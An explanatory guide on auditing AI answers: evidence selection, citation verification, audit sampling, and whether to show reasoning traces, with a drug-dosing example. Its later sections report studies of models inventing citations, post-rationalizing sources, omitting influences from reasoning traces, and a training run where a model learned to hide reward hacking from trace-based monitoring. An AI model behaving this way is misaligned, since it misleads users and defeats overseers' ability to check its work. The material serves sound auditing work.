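Suppose the physician asks whether the file mentions any drug that interacts with rivaroxaban, and the model answers that it doesn't. The model would probably give the same answer if it saw only sentence 3, about allergies, or almost any other single sentence in the file. But no single sentence supports the answer, because it is a claim about the whole file.

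Lin and colleagues give a similar warning about averages. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so a minimal selection could consist of the number 3 alone. They consider the method suitable for counts, since leaving out an item changes the total. But if a model's answer is that 12 officers used force, a selection that includes all 12 shows only that there were at least 12. To rule out a thirteenth, a journalist needs to know that the search covered the entire file.

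For these claims, the display should show the query and filters from the provenance record instead of a minimal selection. It can include a passage from the file as an example, but should not present that passage as the basis of the claim.

### What several minimal sets repair

BLIP can look for more than one minimal selection by repeatedly splitting the document in half and searching the parts that still give the answer. Finding up to five raised the cost from about 1.3 to 1.8 times that of the original question. BLIP may still miss some, and a builder can check for others with two tests from *DocAttriBench* (2026), a benchmark for questions about document pages. One test shows the model only the selected evidence, and the other hides only that evidence. If the model still gives the answer when the evidence is hidden, it has another basis for it, either elsewhere in the document or in its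 memory.

A second selection of evidence helps most when the first matches the answer only by coincidence. Lin and colleagues describe a question about the year a paper appeared. Two passages gave that paper's year, but a third, from the reference list, gave the same year for a different paper. A reader who saw only the third might reject a correct answer. Similarly, a police file may name an officer in both the internal affairs report and a court record, and a journalist can compare the two.

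Two selected passages may not be independent evidence. The cardiologist who recommended 20 mg in December 2025 probably relied on the clearance of 60 from the same month, so sentence 5 adds little to sentences 2 and 4. Readers of the Iraq estimate had the same problem with reports that all came from Curveball. The software should flag passages when its records show that they have a common origin.

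Finding more selections also won't recover the contrary evidence in sentence 6, because each selection has to reproduce the 20 mg answer and that sentence is never needed to produce it.

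## Checking that citations exist, support the claim and were used

Deletion tests require the text that the model received. Most readers have only an answer with links attached, and even an auditor with full access will usually start from the citations. It makes sense to check first whether the source exists, since a source that doesn't exist needs no further checks. A citation for the rivaroxaban dose could fail at any of five points:

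| Question | How to check | How the dosing citation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist and open? | Look up the link, title and authors | No such revision of the label exists |
| Is it on the subject? | Skim it | The link opens the label of another drug |
| Does it support this claim? | Compare the passage with every part of the claim | The passage gives the dose for a different condition |
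| Did the model use it? | Change the source and ask again, or consult the log | The model knew the threshold from training and added the label afterwards |
| Does the source rest on data? | Follow it back to a measurement or study | The page repeats a threshold without giving its origin |

### Whether the source exists and opens

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten commercial AI systems gave when answering research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links did not open. To check whether those pages had ever existed, the researchers searched for them in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a link as invented if the archive had no copy. They classified 3% to 13% of all links this way, though some of these may be real pages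 that the archive never saved.

In a second test with three other models, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on health care failed, compared with 4.0% on mathematics. But dead links are easy to remove. When Rao and colleagues let the models run a link checker and correct their own citations, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were dead. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or websites that block automated access.

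An auditor should not treat every failed lookup as an invented source. In January 2026, Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to nothing. İlter withdrew that figure in November, in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after repeating the audit with the papers' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs. The second audit found that only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were invented. The original software had garbled many identifiers and then failed to find them.

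The 13 citations that were actually fake were hard to catch. Nine combined parts of genuine publications, and two of those had the correct identifier. A link checker would pass one that cited the well-known paper Self-Refine with the right identifier but invented authors and extra words in the title. Automated comparison of author names flagged only two of the nine, so someone had to read the entries.

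Invented references are still rare in published papers, but they are becoming more common. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that found an invented reference in about one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, and one in 277 in early 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), which covers several fields, estimates that authors added nearly 147,000 such references to the literature in 2025. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found them in almost 300 papers from three language-technology conferences, most of them from 2025.

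Asking a model for sources can make it invent more citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open-weight models. Some were base models, which have only learned to predict text, and others had received post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Asking for citations raised the rate of invented ones by 47.8 percentage points more in the post-trained models than in the base models. Ordinary users would see lower rates of invented citations, because a third of the study's questions had no correct source and another third concerned obscure works.

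One explanation is that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, whether or not anyone checks the sources. Naboulsi considers this possible but unproven, since a model that only follows instructions would also produce more citations when asked. Either way, a builder should not have the model write references from memory. The software can number the documents it retrieved, have the model cite them by number, and reject any number that doesn't match a retrieved document.

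### Whether it is on the subject and supports the claim

A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often this happens in *deep research*, where an AI agent runs many web searches and writes a long report with citations. They tested 14 models on questions that required several sources. Software split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations, fetched the cited pages and checked whether each link worked. A language model then judged whether each page was on the subject and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence.

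For the commercial models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported the claims in only 39% to 77% of cases. GPT-5.4 had almost no failed links and 93.7% relevance, but only 47.7% support. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest support, at 76.8%. A reader who opens a link and finds a page on the right subject therefore still knows little about whether the claim is true.

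Support also fell as the researchers let the agents make more tool calls, which are mostly searches and page visits:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, citations with support | Claude Opus 4.6, citations with support |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The rates of working links and relevant sources stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up which page contained which fact as the number of pages grows.

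These figures have several weaknesses. The judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page when rating relevance. The paper doesn't state whether the same limit applied to the test of support, but if it did, a claim backed only by the tenth page of a report would have counted as unsupported. Cutting sources short can matter a good deal. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a study of a small research agent, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45% to 58% when more of the source text was shown.

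The judge also scored uncertain cases as failures, so the remaining 23% to 61% includes claims that may be true and even supported. When several sentences came before a single citation, the software applied the citation to all of them, so a model that cited a page only for the last sentence would lose points for the others. Long reports may contain more such sentences, which could explain some of the decline.

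The judge's errors probably work in the opposite direction. Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand but don't report how often they agreed with it. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and an AI judge agreed 75% of the time on whether a citation supported a claim. When they disagreed about whether a claim had full support, the AI was more lenient in 85% of cases. The judge in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), an audit of Chinese legal reports, did better. Its agreement with an expert scored 0.82, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

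The sample sizes are also unclear. The paper mentions 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions, though they would fit 30. It doesn't give the number of citations at each search limit, so with two tool calls, GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 citations out of 14, and Claude's 80% could be four out of five. But GPT-5.4 also fell from 45.9% to 16.7% between 10 and 150 calls, so a high score by chance at two calls can't explain the whole decline.

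The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, but other studies have also found many citations to real, relevant sources that don't support the claim. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, examined 761,495 citations from ten models with web search and judged that 30.6% misrepresented their source. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites earlier work in which about 30% of the individual statements GPT-4o made with web search lacked support.

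### Newer models and incomplete quotations

A builder can make support easier to check by requiring a word-for-word quotation with every claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested this on 14 models, some newer than those in Onweller's study. The models answered 222 questions from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Software checked whether each quotation appeared in the guideline, and an AI judge decided whether it supported every part of the claim.

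Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 75.6% of its claims, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 73.5%. Nearly all of Claude's other quotations supported part of the claim. For example, a quotation that gives only the 15 mg dose would not fully support the claim that patients with a clearance of 50 or below should take 15 mg, because it leaves out the threshold.

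The missing evidence was usually in the sections the model had read. When Zhang and colleagues had software search those sections for better quotations, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%, and GPT-5.4's rose to 92.7%. A builder can add the same step before showing an answer, and mark any claim for which the search finds no support.

These results look much better than those for web research, but the task was easier because the guidelines contained the answers and the software had already picked out the relevant sections.

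### Which agent introduces the error

Many deep research systems are teams of agents. *Searchers* find and condense web pages, *researchers* combine the results into notes, and an *orchestrator* directs the work and assembles the report. If the report contains an unsupported claim, the builder needs to know which agent introduced it.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each agent's output against the material that agent had received. They worked backwards from a faulty sentence in the final report until they found an agent whose output did not match its input. They distinguished four errors: stating something the input did not support, relying on a note that had no citation, leaving out citations altogether, and giving only some of the citations a sentence needed.

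They applied the method to three open-source systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report started with the orchestrator. Roughly 31% of all the errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were problems with the citations. The researcher agent made mistakes in 70.8% of its sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator, but many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report. The method also counts it as the orchestrator's error when the orchestrator uses a note without a citation, even though another agent wrote the note.

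Agents that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes. In AI-Q, short extracts from single pages were wrong 3.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% for summaries of several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving the orchestrator the extracts instead of the researcher's notes. The share of claims that their citations supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Adding a one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information worked equally well. Both gains are modest given a standard error of three to four points, but neither change lowered the quality of the reports.

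The AI judge matched the human verdict on 38 of 50 sentences (76%), so a builder should read some of the traced errors before redesigning a system based on them. Tracing also requires a log of what each agent received and wrote.

### Whether the model used the source

A citation can pass the first three checks and still be post-rationalized. Wallat and colleagues tested for this in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model designed for RAG. The model answered each question from five documents. They then copied a phrase from a cited statement onto another document and asked again, as in the Joker example. The copied phrase added no evidence, so a model that had relied on the original document had no reason to cite the altered one.

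Command R+ cited the altered document in 57% of cases when the document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% when it was chosen at random from the collection. The paper's headline figure, up to 57% of citations, therefore applies to one kind of document and one model.

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in September 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. For relevant but uncited documents, the citation moved in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, but in only 2.9% on questions about other web pages.

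As a control, they also ran the same documents without the planted words and subtracted the result. This showed how misleading a raw count can be. When they planted words in documents that the model already cited for another sentence, it cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in its new answer. The planted words didn't cause this high rate, because the model cited all of the documents without them.

The control doesn't explain why 57% became one in seven. For relevant but uncited documents, removing the planted words simply restores the original text, in which the model had not cited the document, so the control rate is zero by design. The two tests differ in other ways:

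- Qwen had to give exactly one citation per sentence, so it could cite the altered document only by dropping the original. Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase and may often have kept the original and added the altered one.
- Wallat and colleagues counted only new answers that repeated the copied phrase, which were 63% to 70% of the total. If they had counted the others as cases in which the citation did not move, 57% would have become roughly 36% to 40%.
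- Khan and Bhuyan counted every answer, but only if the sentence making the same claim cited the altered document.
- The models differ in size and training.

Nobody has tested these differences one at a time. For random documents, the two studies roughly agree, with 12% for Command R+ and 10.8% for Qwen on the same collection of questions, so one model is unlikely to be much less faithful than the other.

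Khan and Bhuyan point out that in both experiments, a model told to answer only from the documents may just be following instructions, because the altered document does contain the words of the answer after the planting. They also tested three search agents further trained with rewards for correct answers. None post-rationalized detectably less than the original model, which is unsurprising because the rewards did not depend on which source an agent cited.

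*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that nobody can establish faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs alone, so it examines the model's internal computations. A hospital using a commercial model can't do that, but it can change the source and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a test copy of the label puts the threshold at 30 instead of 50. The man's clearance is 37.7, so software that uses the label should now recommend 20 mg. If it still recommends 15 mg and cites the altered label, it is probably using a threshold from its training. The hospital should run such tests only on copies that can't reach a patient.

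Models also use sources they don't cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims in chatbot answers were supported only by search results that the chatbot retrieved but did not cite.

### Whether the source rests on data

A model can cite a real page, represent it correctly and still mislead the reader if the page itself has no good basis. Seo and colleagues rated whether each source was a suitable type for the question, and judged 27.1% of citations unsuitable. A personal blog may be fine for cooking but not for medicine. Blogs and social media supplied 29.2% of citations and companies 21.1%, compared with 17.5% for official institutions and 8.8% for research. For most models, the share of unsuitable sources was nearly twice as high on subjects such as health, law and money as on others.

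Models that represented their sources accurately tended to choose worse ones. Claude Haiku misrepresented 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% were unsuitable. GPT-5 misrepresented 42.3%, but only 8.0% were unsuitable. A builder who compares models on citation support alone could pick one that accurately reports unsuitable sources. Seo and colleagues attribute most of the differences to the providers' search systems, so restricting the search to suitable sources may help more than changing the model.

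The type of publisher is only a rough guide to a source's reliability, since a blog may link to its data and an official page may give none. The auditor has to trace any claim that matters back to a measurement, a study or a legal text.

She should also look for corrections. The 17.0% figure in İlter's January paper was more than a hundred times too high, but a report citing it would still have pointed to a real paper on the right subject that stated that number and had data behind it.

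### Four measures for a whole report

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Auditable Autonomous Research standard, a set of four measures of how easily someone can audit a research report. The standard assumes that the system keeps a graph linking each claim to its sources through the reasoning steps in between.

- *Provenance coverage* is the number of claims with a complete path back to a source, divided by the number of claims.
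- *Provenance soundness* is the number of citations whose source supports the claim, divided by the number of citations. A judge scores the support from 0 to 1, and the score must exceed a threshold set for the field.
- *Contradiction transparency* is the number of conflicts between sources that the report mentions, divided by the number that exist.
- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to check a claim, given the claim, its path and its sources.

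Suppose a system writes a short report on the rivaroxaban patient. The report makes five claims, and four have a complete path, so coverage is 0.8. Three of its six citations support their claims, so soundness is 0.5. The sources conflict in two places. The two creatinine values lead to different doses, and the cardiologist recommends 20 mg, which conflicts with the label's dose for today's value. The report mentions only the second conflict, so transparency is 0.5. A pharmacist checks three claims in one, two and six minutes, so the average audit effort is three minutes per claim.

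These numbers show more than a single accuracy score would. The builder knows from the low soundness to check the citations, and the pharmacist can ask why one claim took six minutes. But coverage and soundness count every claim or citation equally, so the patient's age matters as much as his creatinine. A report could score 0.8 on coverage even if the one untraceable claim were the dose.

Contradiction transparency is the hardest to measure, because someone must first find all the conflicts. The definition also covers only sources the system retrieved. If the software never retrieved today's creatinine, the report has no conflict to mention and the measure is 0 divided by 0. None of the four measures shows that the model used its sources, unless ordinary software recorded the links in the graph.

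Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. This would make a single link to a 35-page police file look easier to check than three links to single sentences. A builder should time real readers instead. The paper is a proposal and doesn't report scores for any real system.

### How many citations to check

Suppose an auditor picks 15 dose recommendations at random, takes one citation from each, and finds that all 15 pass. She may be tempted to conclude that failures are rare. If a share p of all citations fails, the chance that n random checks all come out clean is

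(1 − p)ⁿ

To find how bad the system could still be, she sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 checks, this gives 18.1%, so at the usual 95% confidence she can't rule out that nearly one citation in five fails. To lower the upper limit to 5%, she needs 59 clean checks, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4. For 1%, she needs 299.

One failure in 15 checks raises the upper limit to about 28%. An auditor who wants to allow for one failure and still keep the limit at 5% needs 93 checks. She should choose the number before she starts, because planning 59 checks and extending the sample to 93 only when one fails gives a bad system a second chance to pass.

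The formula assumes that failures are independent, but they often cluster. Eleven of the 13 invented references in İlter's audit came from two of the 50 papers. Suppose the auditor checks four citations from each of 15 reports and all 60 pass. If the citations in a report tend to all pass or all fail, the 60 checks provide little more information than 15 would, and the upper limit could still be close to 18%. Checking one citation from each of 59 reports is better. If that is impractical, she can calculate the uncertainty as Khan and Bhuyan do, by repeatedly resampling whole questions with all their citations.

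The formula also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If she or her AI judge misses one failure in five, she needs 74 clean checks instead of 59 to put the upper limit on the failure rate at 5%. She can measure what share of failures the judge misses by adding citations she knows are wrong.

Finally, she has to decide which citations to sample. Most citations in a long report support background facts, and finding no errors in 59 of those would tell her little about the dose. If a few citations determine the recommendation, she should check every one of those in each report she examines and sample only the rest.

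## Deciding whether to show the model's written reasoning

A physician who finds the 50 mL/min threshold in the drug label still doesn't know how the software got from the label to a dose for this patient. The reasoning trace might explain this step, and it is easy to display because the model has already written it. Before displaying it, a builder should find out whether the trace shows what determined the answer, and whether people who read it make better decisions.

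### Testing a trace with a planted hint

Researchers can't easily tell what determined a model's answer, so they add a possible influence to the input and check whether the trace mentions it. Suppose a tester gives the dosing software the man's file without the cardiologist's recommendation, and it answers 15 mg. She then adds only the sentence "His cardiologist recommends 20 mg a day" and submits the file again. If the software now answers 20 mg, the new sentence probably changed the answer. In that case, a trace that derives the dose from his kidney function and never mentions the cardiologist is unfaithful.

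A model may answer the same question differently on a second try, so a single changed answer could be chance. Testers therefore use many questions and estimate how many answers would have changed without the hint. Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each, and the hint always points to an option that the model did not choose at first. With the hint, 30 answers switch to the hinted option and 6 switch to the other two options, an average of 3 each. About 3 of the 30 switches would therefore have happened without the hint, which leaves 27 that it caused. If 9 traces mention the hint, it was disclosed in about a third of the cases where it changed the answer.

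Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. After seeing sample questions in which the right answer was always option A, the models chose A more often on new questions and made more mistakes. The effect was larger when the user instead suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from about 60% to 23% in the worst case. The traces gave plausible reasons for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned what had biased the model.

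Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. Later *reasoning models* are trained to reason before they answer, but their traces can also leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two of them with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, 25% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces and 39% of DeepSeek R1's mentioned it. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length doesn't show that it is complete.

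Both models are now far behind the best, so these rates may not apply to current products. But the test is still useful, because a hospital can run it on its own software with the hints that its files contain, such as a colleague's opinion, last year's dose or a default value in the order form.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. Models sometimes learn to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a coding model might rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

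Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning traces, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

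The 61% drop is in a count of words, and it exaggerates how far open hacking declined. If the 26% rise measures the number of hacks, which may be only roughly true, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, and hacks it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored the model by searching its traces for suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased.

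The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable Google run, where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking. Google gives the incident as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

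Traces can become misleading even if nobody penalizes their contents. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning. When the researchers added a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behavior, the model still learned to reward hack, but its trace described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

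A vendor of dosing software could easily repeat Google's mistake with good intentions by asking physicians to rate traces for clarity and training the model on the ratings. Physicians will presumably prefer a tidy calculation to one that mentions a cardiologist's opinion, so the model may learn to leave out the opinion while still following it. If the vendor wants clearer text, it should have a separate program rewrite the trace for display and leave the original alone.

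### Why traces can still be informative

All of these tests concern causes that a model can act on without writing anything down. For example, it can copy a professor's answer without working anything out. On harder problems, the text a model writes is also its working memory. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, questions whether written intermediate steps reflect what the model is doing, but notes that writing them out increases what language models can compute.

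In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, repeated the hint test with hints that were hard to decode. The models almost always wrote out the decoding in their traces. If a model needs to write out a step to get the answer, it can't easily leave that step out of its trace. So a trace is better evidence about a long derivation than about why the model favored one option over another.

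This argument is weaker for the rivaroxaban dose, because ordinary code computes the clearance and the model doesn't need to write out the arithmetic. The model's main contribution may be choosing one creatinine value from the file, which it can do in a single step without writing a reason.

Traces can also expose mistakes that don't involve concealment. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer reported often discovering from a trace that a model had subtly misunderstood the question or failed to process a document. An unread document is a serious fault, and the final answer may give no sign of it. The post is one person's experience, but the fault is easy to confirm by opening the log.

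A trace is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out. If it mentions a creatinine of 1.0 when today's value is 1.6, the physician has good reason to stop. But a trace that mentions the correct value doesn't show that the model used it to reach its conclusion.

### What the leading products show

The developer who wrote that post complained that Google's AI Studio, a website where developers try out Gemini models, had replaced full traces with summaries. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer developers a summary at most. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues note in *Explaining Too Much?* (2026) that ChatGPT typically puts the reasoning in a drop-down that users can open. Full traces are available mainly from open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download and run.

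A builder who uses one of the big commercial models usually has to choose between showing a summary of the model's reasoning and showing none of it. The program that shortens the reasoning may cut the sentence that would have revealed a misreading, because that sentence can seem unnecessary.

The problem with full traces is their length. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small DeepSeek model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens per math question, which is roughly 11,000 words and would take most of an hour to read. Physicians won't read that much before prescribing, and few auditors will read many such traces.

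### When the reader knows something the AI doesn't

A physician who has today's creatinine result on paper, while the software is still using last night's copy of the database, should trust her own information over the software's recommendation. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI's reasoning makes people less likely to override it when they have information it lacks.

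In the study, 752 people acted as hiring managers. They saw each candidate's ratings for education and experience, along with ten past hiring decisions to learn from. They made a decision, saw a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and decided again, earning money for each correct decision. After 20 candidates, they also saw a third rating, for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other two. The AI never had this rating, and the researchers told the participants so.

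One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second group also saw a brief line of reasoning, and a third saw three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first 20 candidates | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, once participants knew more than it did | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
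| Increase in accuracy from first to second 20, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

The third rating made everyone follow the AI less, as it should have, but participants who saw reasoning adjusted less than those who didn't. They agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often, or less than one extra candidate in 20. This difference is notable mainly because it appeared even though participants had to commit to their own decision first and knew exactly which fact the AI was missing, two safeguards a builder might count on. Brief reasoning had about the same effect as long reasoning.

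The safest reading of Chen and colleagues' results is that the reasoning made people follow the AI more, whether or not they knew something it didn't. They go further and conclude that the reasoning led people to use less of their own knowledge, citing the smaller increases in accuracy. But some of the difference of two to three points probably arose because people who saw the reasoning started from a higher level. The reasoning had slightly improved their decisions in the first part, where the AI's judgments were better than theirs and following the AI helped.

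The participants were online workers judging fictional candidates. Chen and colleagues think physicians might trust their own knowledge more, or might be swayed more by a trace full of medical terms.

### Full traces, summaries and bare answers

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with an AI chat beside them. They chose problems on which the AI was right only half the time. One group got only the AI's answers, and another got a summary of the reasoning with each answer. The third had to read the full reasoning trace, then press a button if they wanted to see the answer.

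| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems participants thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The full-trace group did worst, but the trace may not be the reason. GPT-5's full trace isn't available, so this group used gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller model, while the other two used GPT-5. The researchers made the comparison fairer by picking problems on which both models scored the same. But participants could also ask the AI other questions, and the smaller model may have given worse replies. The button was another difference. The experiment can't show how much of the lower score came from reading a long trace.

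The comparison between answers and summaries is cleaner because both groups used GPT-5. The summary raised trust without improving scores, and it didn't help people judge their own work. In all three groups, people who thought they had done well had hardly done better than the rest.

Reading the summary also takes time. The summary group averaged 59 minutes and the answer-only group 43, though the summary group also had to rate the reasoning after every problem. If reading the summary adds time but doesn't help people catch more errors, the condition p × q × L > c isn't met, and the summary isn't worth reading, however serious an error would be.

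This agrees with the user study in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, where reasoning traces also made people more likely to accept the model's answers, but no better at judging them.

### Which errors readers miss

In the rivaroxaban case, every statement in the dangerous trace is true and the calculation is correct, but it uses last year's creatinine and leaves out today's. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Critical or Compliant?* that readers are particularly bad at noticing such omissions.

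In one study, researchers planted errors in AI reasoning about whether the behavior in a scene, presented in words and a picture, was morally acceptable. Some versions skipped an important premise or step, some contradicted themselves, and some contained invented details. Each of the 800 participants read one version and answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
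|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Omission | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Because 15.5% of participants reported an error where there was none, omissions raised the reporting rate by only about 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for contradictions. The participants were also answering a direct question about errors, and a physician who simply reads a trace before prescribing would probably notice fewer. When Park and colleagues examined the reasoning that six models produced unprompted, omissions were the most common error.

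Confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely" cut readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but barely changed their trust or agreement. So a builder could not have detected the harm by asking users how much they trusted the system.

People who agreed with the AI's judgment reported fewer errors. Agreement may make readers careless, or readers who spot an error may then reject the judgment. The second explanation is at least as plausible, because participants answered the question about errors first.

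*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also found that a confident tone influences people. In the study, 68 people saw answers to factual questions along with reasoning that was either correct or flawed. In one example, the flawed version put Miami in California but still correctly concluded that Miami is not on the West Coast. Some versions ended with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

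Participants accepted 94% of the answers that came with correct reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. They accepted 96% when the model expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed doubt. A single sentence of confidence or doubt, with no evidence, made at least as much difference as a mistake in the reasoning. Accepting an answer despite flawed reasoning isn't always wrong, since someone who already knows where Miami is can ignore the mistake.

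It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay, or only when the participant pressed a button. With only 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it gives builders no reason to think that hiding persuasive reasoning behind a button makes it harmless.

Many participants told Sun and colleagues that they used the reasoning to check the answer, and some described finding a mistake that way. They were especially wary when the conclusion did not match the reasoning. They wanted separate steps, explicit uncertainty, and a summary with the full reasoning available. These accounts are the study's best evidence that people want traces for good reasons, but they don't establish that the people who felt they were checking caught more errors.

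### Which form makes errors easiest to find

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people the same reasoning in six formats and asked them to find the faulty step, if there was one. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning for problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research, and the researchers planted one error in some versions.

| Format | Overall favorite | Found the faulty step | Reported an error in correct reasoning |
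|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan first, then the steps | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then the steps | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

Plain steps worked best, although slightly more people preferred the version with a plan. A plan may make reasoning look organized without making a wrong number easier to see.

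The numbers behind these percentages are small. The plan's lead in popularity is 13 people to 11. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% would fit 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference that could well be chance. The difference in finding the faulty step, 95.5% against 57.1%, is much harder to explain by chance. But the formats were not tested in quite the same way. Only the smaller problems and the template had errors planted in the factual questions, while the plain steps had them only in arithmetic and logic, where mistakes may be easier to spot.

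The traces were also very short, averaging about four steps, so the result doesn't support showing thousands of words of raw reasoning. For long traces, the best available evidence supports adding more structure. Felder and colleagues built a tool that groups a trace into labeled phases, with summaries that expand to show the original text. In their study of 18 people, readers understood the model's strategy better and with less effort than from the raw text. Understanding a strategy is different from finding an error, though, and they don't claim that the trace reflects what the model computed.

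Lim and colleagues found that people can locate errors in short reasoning, but Fernandes and colleagues found that a summary didn't help people solve problems. The most likely reason for the difference is that the participants had different goals. Lim's participants were looking for a faulty step, while Fernandes's wanted to solve the problem and had an answer in front of them. If so, a trace will help someone inspecting the system more than someone trying to make a decision.

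### When to show a trace, to whom and in what form

Developers and auditors should have the fullest trace they can get. They can compare it with the log, and one misread document may explain hundreds of wrong answers. If an audit requires the raw trace, that is a reason to consider an open-weight model. Developers and auditors should not approve a system just because its traces look sound, since the traces did not reveal the faults in the hint tests or in Google's training run.

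The physician should first see the few lines from the provenance record, and see the model's reasoning trace only if she asks for it. The lines show her the creatinine value and its date without an argument for the dose. A trace sometimes reveals a misreading, and some users want one, but the experiments mostly found that reasoning made people more willing to accept an answer without making them better at judging it. None of the experiments tested physicians with their own patients, so a hospital that wants to offer traces should compare how many planted errors its staff catch with and without them.

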